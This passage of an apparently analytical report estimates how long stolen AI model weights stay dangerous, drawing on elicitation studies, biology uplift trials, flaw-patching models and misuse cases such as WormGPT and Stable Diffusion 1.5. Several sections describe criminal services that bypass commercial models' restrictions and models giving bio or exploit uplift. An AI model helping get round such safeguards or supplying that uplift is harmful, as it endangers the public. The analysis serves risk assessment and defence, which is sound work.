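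More time doesn't always help. In tests on medical questions, every model AISI tried stopped improving within its usual allowance. AISI thinks extra time helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running its code. The testing method may add to this difference. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which explains AISI's approach in detail, let models submit up to 999 answers to a problem. A hacker could make that many attempts on a copy of a program, but not on a live system that locks the account after a few failures.

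A model that fails a task after reaching its token limit may also fail with a higher limit. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that reached its limit on about 81 percent of the hacking problems it failed. The analysis suggested that a much higher limit would make almost no difference. The only way to find out whether more tokens would help a model is to keep raising the limit until its success rate stops rising.

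AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computing time than older ones, which tend to level off, so old models are a poor guide to the files developers are guarding now. Extra computing time may bring out little hidden capability in a file from 2023 but a lot in a recent one.

### Where the growth stops

Better methods and further training can't bring out an ability that a model didn't acquire in pretraining, the long first stage when it learns from trillions of tokens. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a model that matched OpenAI's o1-preview at reasoning after further training on only 1,000 examples. That is far too few to teach reasoning from nothing, so the model had probably acquired the ability in pretraining, and the examples only taught it to write its reasoning out.

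*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that a model pretrained only on faultless mathematical solutions did not learn to correct errors, and a short period of later training failed to teach it. Researchers could add the skill only by training for about as long as the original pretraining. A thief with enough money and hardware could do that, but the stolen file would then save them less work. However, very long reinforcement learning can sometimes extend what a model can do, according to the same paper.

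How close a model is to its limit depends on the subject. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) collected scores for thousands of models and estimated the best result that developers achieved for each amount of pretraining. For four of six benchmarks, this limit hardly changed from one period to the next. In mathematics it kept rising, so developers were getting more out of the same amount of computing power. Models that had only been pretrained were already close to the limit on tests that mainly require knowledge, but well below it in mathematics. The comparison probably overstates how much a fixed checkpoint could improve, because a newer model with the same amount of pretraining may have had better data, and a thief can't change the data that went into an old file.

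These results suggest that a checkpoint is most likely to grow more dangerous in fields such as programming and hacking, where a computer can check the answer and reasoning matters more than stored facts. The danger probably grows more slowly where the model mainly supplies knowledge, or where checking an answer takes weeks in a laboratory.

Davidson and colleagues propose a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start at a level of capability somewhat below the one considered dangerous. That is sensible for a new model, when nobody knows which methods will appear. If an old checkpoint passed its tests in 2024 and hasn't been tested since, nobody knows what it can do with current methods, but the developer still has the file and can find out. It can repeat the original tests with the best current harness and a generous allowance of computing time. Because the weights haven't changed,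 any lasting increase in the score comes from the way the testers use them, and a thief could use them the same way.

### LLaMA after the leak

These experiments show what researchers can do with an old file, but not whether people who want to cause harm use old files. Meta's LLaMA is the obvious case to check because it leaked. Anyone could download it online about a week after Meta announced it to researchers in early 2023.

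Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discussed the leak a few days later in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They pointed out that slightly weaker models such as GPT-J had been free for years, and that despite many warnings they could find no documented case of anyone using one maliciously, apart from a research study. They proposed that if there were still no reports of malicious use after a few months, people should reconsider the risk. In a June 2023 letter to Meta about the leak, published by Senator Hawley's office (2023), US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal warned of the potential for spam, fraud, malware and harassment. Well-documented crimes that investigators traced to the leaked file are hard to find.

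LLaMA therefore looks fairly harmless by Narayanan and Kapoor's test, and their explanation is plausible. They argued that writing the text was never the hard part of spam or disinformation. A spammer's main difficulty is finding the few people who will fall for it, and LLaMA didn't help with that.

But the test is much weaker for stolen weights than for hosted models, because no company is watching the copies and a phishing email doesn't identify the model that wrote it. LLaMA was also weak by today's standards, so its record is decent evidence that a weak model can leak without causing visible harm, but almost no evidence about what would happen if a strong model leaked.

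### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an open-weight image generator from 2022. A more advanced successor, Stable Diffusion XL, and a strong competitor, FLUX (August 2024), have since come out. A technical report from Europol (2026), the European Union's police agency, found that many people on dark-web forums still use the 2022 model to make images of child sexual abuse, and that they recommend it for beginners and people with weaker computers. These three were the most popular base models for this purpose.

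In this case an old file continued to do serious harm years after better models had replaced it. Its users could have used newer models for free, but some kept the old one because it was good enough and easy to run. They also improved it. Europol describes a trade in small add-on files that change what a model produces, and notes that more popular models attract more of them. Add-ons made for a popular model can therefore help keep it in use after it is outdated.

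Others in the same community moved on to newer models. Europol reports that FLUX became popular very quickly and that WAN, a newer model for making video, was becoming more popular. In *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that tracks child sexual abuse material, reports finding 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. The count includes only videos its analysts came across, but such a large increase presumably came mainly from better video models, as more use of a still-image generator from 2022 would hardly explain it.

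### WormGPT

*WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025), written for the security company Cato Networks, traces the history of WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals. Its creator announced it on a hacking forum in March 2023 and released it in June for about €60 to €100 a month. It ran on GPT-J, a free model from 2021 with 6 billion weights, so people were willing to pay for a two-year-old model without restrictions even though the much better ChatGPT was already available. The service closed in August 2023, on the day a journalist named the man behind it.

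Other sellers then took over the name. Simonovich examined a WormGPT that appeared in October 2024 and concluded that it ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. Another, from February 2025, used xAI's hosted model Grok, with instructions meant to bypass its restrictions. He relied largely on the chatbots' responses to his questions, which isn't conclusive evidence. *Malla* (2024), a study of criminal chatbot services, also found that it is often hard to tell which model a service uses. Still, the later services probably did run on different models from the original. Ciancaglini and Sancho think it very unlikely that they share anything with it except the name. WormGPT is therefore evidence of what criminals want, but it doesn't show that anyone kept using the GPT-J version.

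By the end of 2025, according to Ciancaglini and Sancho, most criminal chatbots were commercial models whose restrictions the sellers had bypassed. One service, Xanthorox, advertised a private model on its own machines for $300 a month, but apparently passed its customers' requests to a mainstream model from a company such as Google. People could download unrestricted models for free and run them themselves, but none was as powerful. Criminals who relied on commercial models accepted the risk of losing access at any moment in return for a better model.

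*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 173 unrestricted models made from 98 open-source ones, and found them in applications for hacking, malicious code and erotic role-play. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, reports that some criminal services run on older models that were once among the best and are still good enough to deceive people or write working malicious scripts.

The market for criminal chatbots also weakens the case for leaving closed models out of the baseline for marginal hazard. Ordinary cybercriminals can evidently get around the restrictions on current closed models, so a stolen checkpoint a year or two old would add little to what they can already do. Leaving closed models out makes more sense for attackers who need secrecy, such as state agencies, or whose requests would trigger the strictest filters.

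### Keeping the old model or moving to a better one

People seem to keep an old model when their task has a fixed standard. An abusive image that was realistic enough for its maker in 2023 is realistic enough now, and no opponent is making the task harder. People switch when an opponent keeps improving, as when companies patch their software, or when a newer model can do something entirely new, such as generate video. Needing new hardware, or losing the add-ons and habits built up around the old model, also discourages switching.

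Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a misleading comparison for a stolen frontier checkpoint in one respect, because its users value it for running on weak computers, while a frontier checkpoint needs a lot of expensive hardware. A beginner would have no reason to choose a frontier checkpoint over a lighter free model. The thieves most likely to keep an old one are well-funded groups that have built their own tools around it and have a task it already does well. Even then, continued use doesn't prove that the checkpoint adds to the harm. The people who stayed with Stable Diffusion 1.5 could have done the same thing with a newer free model, so taking the old one away would have prevented little.

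Each pattern would leave different traces. If misusers keep an old model, police will go on finding it on seized computers, and new tutorials and add-ons for it will appear long after its successor is released. The harm will continue but stay much the same in kind. If misusers switch to newer models, the old one will fade from forum discussions, criminal services will keep their brand names while changing the model they run on, and new types of harm will follow soon after new releases. A stolen checkpoint that stays in one group's hands may leave none of these traces. If the thieves offer it for sale, a price that collapses when a comparable free model comes out suggests that buyers only wanted the best model they could get. If the price holds up, the checkpoint probably does something for them that the free model can't.

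## Estimating the remaining biological hazard

Biology is the strongest case for a stolen checkpoint staying dangerous for years. A software company can often patch a flaw within days of learning about it, but protecting people against a new pathogen takes much longer. The first COVID-19 vaccines to pass large trials reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast, and most of the world waited longer. A laboratory method that works today will almost certainly still work in ten years, so a model's advice about it will still be usable.

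This persistence matters only if the model gives real help. The evidence on that depends heavily on whether researchers tested people at a computer or in a laboratory.

### Large gains at the computer

The earliest studies found that language models gave little help with biological attacks. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) review two of them in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. In an OpenAI test with 100 participants, GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage over the internet alone. A RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without a language model.

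Models from 2025 did much better. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several leading models, while the others had only the internet. Access to the models raised average accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, a little more than threefold. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

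Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which makes the result less impressive. The study was also fairly small. Ten people did all the written tests, and 47 others with programming experience did the coding tasks.

In one long virology task, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave every participant the key published paper, and the AI group did no better than the internet group (53 against 58 percent). They suspect the paper removed the need to search for information, where the models would have helped. Some missing instructions and model refusals make this result less reliable. But if their explanation is right, much of the uplift is help with finding and understanding material that is already public.

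### Weak results in the laboratory

Making a pathogen takes practical skill as well as knowledge. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a harmless three-day procedure. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. With groups this small, chance alone would give the o1 group a lead at least that large about a quarter of the time.

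*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial. It involved 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. A randomly chosen 77 had access to leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked without human guidance for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. Their five tasks together modelled the process of recreating a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

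Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the internet group. But there were signs that AI helped modestly with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had higher completion rates for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

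Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that novices needed to see how to do the work. But some novices also had trouble with a step that required no lab skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. One of the core tasks began with a choice that participants could make at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but only 29 had gone on to use a combination that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate for the practical part could be as high as 41 percent (12 of 29), compared with the 21 percent (12 of 56) implied by the original count.

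The models often gave wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. But a stolen checkpoint keeps its mistakes along with its abilities, so someone who stole a mid-2025 model would continue to be misled by the same bad advice unless they had a better source to check it against.

### An undetected effect is not zero

The large trial's main result is consistent with AI having no effect, but also with a fairly large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people finished that the trial became much less sensitive. It would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance if AI had tripled them.

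Treating an undetected effect as zero is a serious mistake when the possible harm is very large. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a checkpoint adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly probability of a catastrophe that would kill 100,000 people, and that otherwise it adds nothing. The expected increase in the yearly probability is 0.01 percentage points, which amounts to ten expected deaths a year, although the most likely increase is zero.

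The trial is still decent evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn many novices into competent virologists within eight weeks. Its pooled estimate suggests that an average effect larger than 2.6-fold is unlikely.

It is unclear how well this carries over to a real attacker. One of the trial's authors warns, in a post for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, that such trials may underestimate what people can eventually do with a model. Many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models (40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture), and outsiders can take months to build useful tools around a new model. A thief would have years to do both. On the other hand, the trial supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and it split the work into separate tasks, whereas a real attacker would have to find the equipment and join the steps together.

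### Whether novices are the right people to test

Some critics think novice trials miss the people who matter most, those with some scientific training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had scientifically trained members. The FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001. People with some training can ask a model better questions and notice when it is wrong, so they can probably exploit a new capability before novices can. By the time a novice trial finds a clear effect, models may have been helping trained people for a year or more.

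The argument for testing novices is that there are many of them. Very few people want to cause mass death, and the large majority of those who do will be untrained, because most people are. A small improvement in novices' chances of success could therefore matter a lot.

Chan and colleagues recommend measuring uplift separately for different kinds of attacker. Someone working alone mainly gains information and help with troubleshooting, but still has to do the laboratory work. An organised group can divide that work among people with different skills. State programmes may gain less in relative terms because they are already capable, but even a modest gain could have larger consequences when combined with their specialist staff and advanced equipment.

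On stolen weights, the critics have the better argument. Few people could steal a frontier checkpoint or afford the hardware to run it, and those few could probably hire biologists too. So the most important uplift is what a model adds to a capable team, and nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of that. According to the post for METR, too, the 2025 trial directly tested only one kind of threat, and trials with expert teams would probably be substantially harder to run.

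### What newer models can do

There doesn't seem to be a published laboratory trial of 2026 models on a similar scale either, so the evidence about them comes from weaker tests. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee et al., 2026) found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative. Recent improvement is concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter more for real-world risk.

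Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic thinks, with some uncertainty, that it could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, puts that model in the same category.

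*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which teams used the next version, Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which details mattered.

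Other tests found a similar weakness. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next step. The best two agents met about 41 percent of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they had much of the knowledge they needed. Such hints would usually have to come from an experienced biologist, which is another reason to worry more about skilled teams than about novices.

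The 2025 trial is fairly good evidence about mid-2025 checkpoints and poor evidence about later ones. The owner of a particular checkpoint could run a new trial on it. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, and four new frontier models came out while it was under way. A trial like this is too slow for most release decisions, but it can still help an owner decide how long to guard an old file, because the file will not change during the trial.

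The hazard added by theft also depends on the safeguards on the hosted versions. Nearly 90 percent of the AI users studied by Zhang, Knight and colleagues showed no sign of difficulty getting past those safeguards, so stealing one of those models would have given them little more. Anthropic now puts stronger biological safeguards on the public version of its best model and gives only vetted users direct access to the less restricted version. A thief would avoid both the safeguards and the vetting, so theft now adds more to the hazard.

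### How a small yearly risk adds up

Suppose that a stolen checkpoint adds a probability $p$ of a biological catastrophe each year. If $p$ never changes, the chance of at least one catastrophe within $T$ years is

$$1-(1-p)^T$$

With $p$ at 0.1 percent, this comes to about 1 percent over ten years and 9.5 percent over a century.

Now suppose that better defences halve the yearly chance every three years. Each year's chance is then about 0.79 times that of the year before, and for small probabilities the total over all future years is approximately

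$$\frac{p}{1-2^{-1/3}} \approx 4.85\,p$$

The cumulative chance has a limit of just under 0.5 percent, even if the file works forever. The table shows how much the cumulative chance depends on when defences start to improve and how fast they improve. All figures are percentages and assume a starting chance of 0.1 percent a year.

| Yearly chance | First 3 years | First 10 years | All time |
|---|---|---|---|
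| Never falls | 0.30 | 1.0 | Approaches 100 |
| Halves every 10 years | 0.28 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Constant for 5 years, then halves every 3 years | 0.30 | 0.83 | 1.0 |
| Halves every 3 years from the start | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.48 |

If defences improve from the start, about nine tenths of the all-time risk falls within the first ten years. A five-year delay in improving them doubles the all-time risk.

The 0.1 percent is only an illustration, but forecasts give a rough idea of the scale of the risk. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked biologists, biosecurity experts and people with strong forecasting records to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent after they learned the results of the 2025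 trial. Among those who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18 to 0.10 percent.

These forecasts include laboratory accidents and attacks without AI, so 0.1 percent is probably far too high for one stolen checkpoint of that generation. If the right figure is a tenth of that, every finite total in the table also shrinks to about a tenth. But the forecasters said their median estimate would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 percent if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from AI. They evidently thought a much more helpful generation of models could add several tenths of a percentage point a year, although a copy held by one group would presumably add less than models available to everyone.

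### Defences that could bring the risk down

DNA synthesis screening is the nearest thing biology has to a software patch. Companies that make DNA to order can check customers and compare their orders with known dangerous sequences. Chan and colleagues call synthesis a critical control point because it is where a design on a computer becomes a physical molecule. Better screening reduces the danger from every model at once, including stolen ones. A developer could also help test new screening software against an old checkpoint.

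Screening DNA orders has gaps, however. Systems that look for similarity to known threats may miss a sequence that does the same thing but looks different, and AI can help design such sequences. Benchtop machines that make DNA are also becoming more common, which makes it harder to check every order. Someone who already works with dangerous material may not need to order anything.

Surveillance, such as testing sewage and hospital samples for unusual pathogens, gives health authorities more time to isolate patients and start work on treatments. This doesn't prevent an attack, but it makes a release less likely to become a catastrophe. Vaccines also limit the harm from a release, and AI may shorten their development. But unlike a software patch, a vaccine has to reach people one at a time, and its protection can fade.

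The effects of these defences multiply. If screening, surveillance and vaccines each independently cut the remaining risk by a fifth over three years, together they would leave $0.8^3$, or 51 percent, of it. That is roughly the halving in the calculation. It wouldn't require a breakthrough in any one defence, but all three would have to keep improving, and nobody has shown that they will.

Laboratory automation could raise the risk instead. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which instructions written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high successfully directed a robot to assemble DNA. If machines take over more of the practical work, the lack of skill that held back novices in 2025 will matter less, and an old checkpoint could become more useful to an attacker without any change to its weights. Anyone who assumes that the hazard halves every three years should therefore check every few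 years whether defences have improved enough to support that rate, and use a slower one if they haven't.

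## Estimating the remaining cyber hazard

A model that is good at hacking finds mistakes in software. Once a developer has fixed a mistake and users have installed the update, no stolen checkpoint can exploit that mistake on their machines. The absolute hazard of a checkpoint can therefore fall much faster in cyber than in biology.

How quickly it falls depends on whether defenders find the flaws that the thief's model would find. Any one model finds only some of the flaws in a body of code. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 in the Firefox browser over two weeks, according to Anthropic, and its maker, Mozilla, shipped fixes in Firefox 148. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla then found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Someone who had stolen Opus 4.6 and tried it on the repaired browser would probably have found few flaws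 that Mozilla had missed. (Part of the difference between 22 and 271 may come from a longer search, though.)

A better harness or more computing time may help a thief find more flaws with the stolen model later, but defenders can use the same improvements. A developer that discovers a theft can run the same checkpoint on widely used software and report the flaws it finds before the thief finds them. One run wouldn't be enough, since two runs of the same model can find different flaws. If each run had a one in five chance of finding a given flaw, ten runs would still miss about 11 percent of such flaws.

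### A model of flaws running out

Suppose that a stolen checkpoint could find 1,000 flaws in the software people use today. Defenders fix a fraction $f$ of the remaining flaws each quarter, and new code adds $a$ flaws that the checkpoint could also find. The number left then changes from one quarter to the next by

$$N_{t+1} = (1-f)\,N_t + a$$

If defenders fix half of the remaining flaws each quarter and nobody adds new ones, the number falls from 1,000 to 500, 250, 125 and then about 63 after a year. If programmers add 100 flaws a quarter, 250 remain after a year. The number eventually settles at $a/f$, where $a$ is the number of flaws added each quarter and $f$ is the fraction fixed. Here that is 200, because defenders then fix 100 flaws a quarter, as many as programmers add.

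Developers can also check new code before they release it. The last column of the table assumes that these checks catch nine tenths of new flaws, so only 10 a quarter get through.

| Share fixed each quarter | Left after a year, no new flaws | Left after a year, 100 new a quarter | Long run, 100 new a quarter | Long run, 10 new a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63 | 250 | 200 | 20 |
| 25% | 316 | 590 | 400 | 40 |
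| 10% | 656 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

If developers fix old code slowly and release new code unchecked, attackers using the checkpoint will always have targets. In the long run, checking new code matters as much as fixing old code, and it is probably easier because nobody has installed the new code yet.

The danger falls more slowly than the number of flaws, since an attacker may need only one. If a target has $n$ findable flaws on average, scattered at random, the chance that it has at least one is $1-e^{-n}$. Cutting the average from 3 to 0.6, the same proportional fall as from 1,000 to 200, lowers this chance only from 95 to 45 percent. Defenders do better when an attack needs two different flaws in a row. If the average for each kind falls from 3 to 0.6, the chance that the target has both falls from 90 to 20 percent.

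### Signs of depletion

Mozilla argues in *The zero-days are numbered* (a zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before a fix exists) that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Its reasoning fits the model above, because a browser has finite code and one organisation controls all of it.

Microsoft's monthly fixes don't yet show that the supply of flaws is running out. The company fixed nearly 200 flaws in June 2026, at least 570 in July and 398 in August (Krebs 2026, *Microsoft Plugs Nearly 400 Security Holes*). It fixed nearly 1,000 in September and over 1,400 in October, numbers it attributes to language models (Krebs 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). November's total was 1,093, compared with about 100 a month a year earlier (Krebs 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). That is lower than October's, but one lower month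 is not much evidence of a trend.

These counts are hard to interpret because the number of fixes depends on how many people and models are looking for flaws and how fast engineers can write and test repairs. Better models also find flaws that older ones couldn't. Microsoft could therefore be fixing more flaws every month while a checkpoint stolen a year ago finds fewer and fewer. To measure depletion for that checkpoint, someone would have to run it again on current software with the same budget.

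Some indirect evidence suggests that different searchers find the same flaws. In November 2026, Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its models listed 1,654 of 7,349 entries as duplicates, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Some of these may be repeats of Anthropic's own findings. But VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, had noticed in September that maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. If independent searchers overlap this much, a thief's model will often find flaws that others have already found.

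### Waiting for someone to write the fix

A flaw that has been found remains a hazard until someone repairs it. The best test so far is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, rather than releasing it to the public, so that they could repair their code before attackers had a similar model. The organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month.

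Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. By 22 May it had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. This count was early, since the usual deadline for a fix is 90 days. Serious flaws took only two weeks to patch on average, but several maintainers said they had no spare capacity, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

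The backlog then grew. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that in November the ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers. VulnCheck counted only 15 new fixes since early September. At that rate, there would be almost no depletion.

The ledger probably makes things look worse than they are. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, reports that Anthropic's separate dashboard counted 629 flaws for which maintainers had published a fix, whether or not they had replied to the report. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) put the dashboard's September count at 421. That is 208 more fixes in about eight weeks, while the ledger listed roughly 2,100 reported flaws as unfixed. If both sources are roughly right, maintainers were fixing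 about 15 percent of the backlog each quarter. This is well below the half assumed earlier, but much better than 15 fixes in two months.

Even 15 percent may be too low, because some reports don't describe real flaws and will never need a fix. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 reports he had assessed or published by November. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5 percent of a set of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. But the backlog includes only flaws that Anthropic has reported. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that the company's models had found over 29,000 possible flaws by October, and that people had reviewed about 6,000 of them.

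Volunteers also get reports from everyone else who has a capable model. Willison (2026) quotes the maintainer of rclone, a program for copying files to online storage, who had received about 20 security reports in ten years and then more than 40 in a month. About three quarters of them contained something worth looking at.

Companies that repair their own software move faster. Anthropic says businesses used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and that they were this fast mostly because they didn't have to coordinate with anyone else. As KIberblick notes, the ledger leaves out repairs Glasswing's partners make to their own products, so outsiders can't calculate the project's overall repair rate. Repairing half the flaws each quarter seems plausible for a company like Mozilla, but much too fast for an overworked volunteer.

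AI could also write the repairs, but it has been less reliable at this than at finding the flaws. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious and complicated flaws under various conditions. The models often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or changed how the program behaved. Six difficult cases are weak evidence about routine repairs, and newer models may do better. Still, a patient attacker may be able to exploit some flaws that a ledger marks as fixed.

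### What a thief gains by being early

*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) compares restricted access to a quarantine, which gives people time but doesn't cure anything. This time is sometimes called an adaptation buffer, the period between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. Stealing the weights gives the thief the capability before that period ends, even if everyone else still has to wait.

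Glasswing's buffer was short because the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that could also build complete attacks on its own, within about five months, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. In the simple model without new code, defenders who fix half of the remaining flaws each quarter would have about 315 of the original 1,000 left after five months, while those who fix 15 percent would have about 760. A thief who took the weights on the first day would have had all 1,000 flaws to exploit and no competition from other attackers.

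Keeping the weights secret in the first few months is more valuable when defenders make repairs quickly, because they fix more flaws each month before attackers can look for them. If defenders repair almost nothing in that time, secrecy only delays the same attacks.

### Between the fix and the user

A published fix protects users only once they install it, and until then attackers can use it to find the flaw. In a study for Epoch AI, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model produced a working attack on each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, for about $1,000 per version. It had up to 48 hours for each attempt, and the fastest took 12.

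The $1,000 excludes more than $100,000 that the researchers spent preparing and testing the experiment. They also spent around $100,000 on Google's Chrome browser without success, so the result doesn't apply to every browser. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder.

This result complicates the idea of depletion, because a weak model that can't find a flaw on its own may still be able to exploit it once someone has published the repair. Defenders who use better models to find and fix more flaws protect people who update promptly, but may expose people who don't to attackers with older models. An old stolen checkpoint could therefore become more dangerous to those people for a while. However, the experiment used a free model, so an attacker could do the same without stealing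 one.

Most organisations take much longer to install updates than browsers do. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, gives a median patching time of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to use and 107 days for others. The data are from February 2026, before Mythos Preview, and patching times may have changed since. Companies now have many more updates to install, and they often test each one first in case it breaks other software.

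A median of 87 days is close to the model's half each quarter, but it measures a different delay, which comes on top of the time needed to write the fix. Suppose that developers fix half of the remaining flaws each quarter and that, from the quarter after each fix, half of the machines still without it install it. After $t$ quarters, the share of the original flaws still open on an average machine is

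$$\frac{t+1}{2^t}$$

After a year this fraction is 5/16, which leaves about 313 of the original 1,000 flaws instead of 63. The number takes almost two more quarters to fall to 125.

Other measurements are less encouraging. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26 percent of the known exploited flaws detected on their systems, and that repairs were taking longer (Sultan, 2026, *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*). At 1,293 companies, 86 to 97 percent of the serious flaws still open were more than 90 days old (Zorz, 2026, *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*). The second finding makes repairs look slower than they are, because a count of open flaws misses the ones fixed quickly, but it does show that the companies have a large backlog of old flaws.

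### How long known flaws stay useful to attackers

Attackers usually move faster than the people installing updates. According to the security company Rapid7, 71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026). *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (Axios, 2026) describes an attacker who took nine hours to turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack on government customers.

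But attacks can continue for years. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is eight months old*, compared the dates of 1,732 entries and found a median of 242 days between a flaw's publication and its listing. The gap was more than a year for 45 percent of entries and more than 1,348 days (about 3.7 years) for a quarter.

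Heaton's figures overstate how long attackers wait, because CISA may list a flaw well after the first attack, and it started the catalogue only in late 2021, when many of the flaws were already old. This probably explains much of the disagreement with Rapid7. Neither source measures when attackers stop using a flaw, which would be the most useful number here. But CISA has little reason to add a three-year-old flaw to a list of urgent repairs unless many systems still have it.

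Attackers use very few of the flaws that researchers find. Krebs quotes a security researcher who counted 26 Microsoft flaws added to CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-October, by which time Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000. VulnCheck traced the discovery of 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found evidence of attacks on two. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) also reports that attacks concentrate on a small, high-impact group of flaws.

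This can be reassuring, since most of the backlog may never hurt anyone. It can also mean that attackers already have more flaws than they need, in which case fixing several thousand others won't reduce attacks by much. For estimating the remaining hazard, how quickly the few flaws attackers prefer are fixed matters more than the total number of flaws.

### Devices that never get the update

Browsers and cloud services can receive a fix within days, but some devices stay in use after their maker has stopped supporting them. If an attacker uses a stolen checkpoint to find a new flaw in one of these devices, $f$ in the model is zero, and the flaw remains until someone replaces the device.

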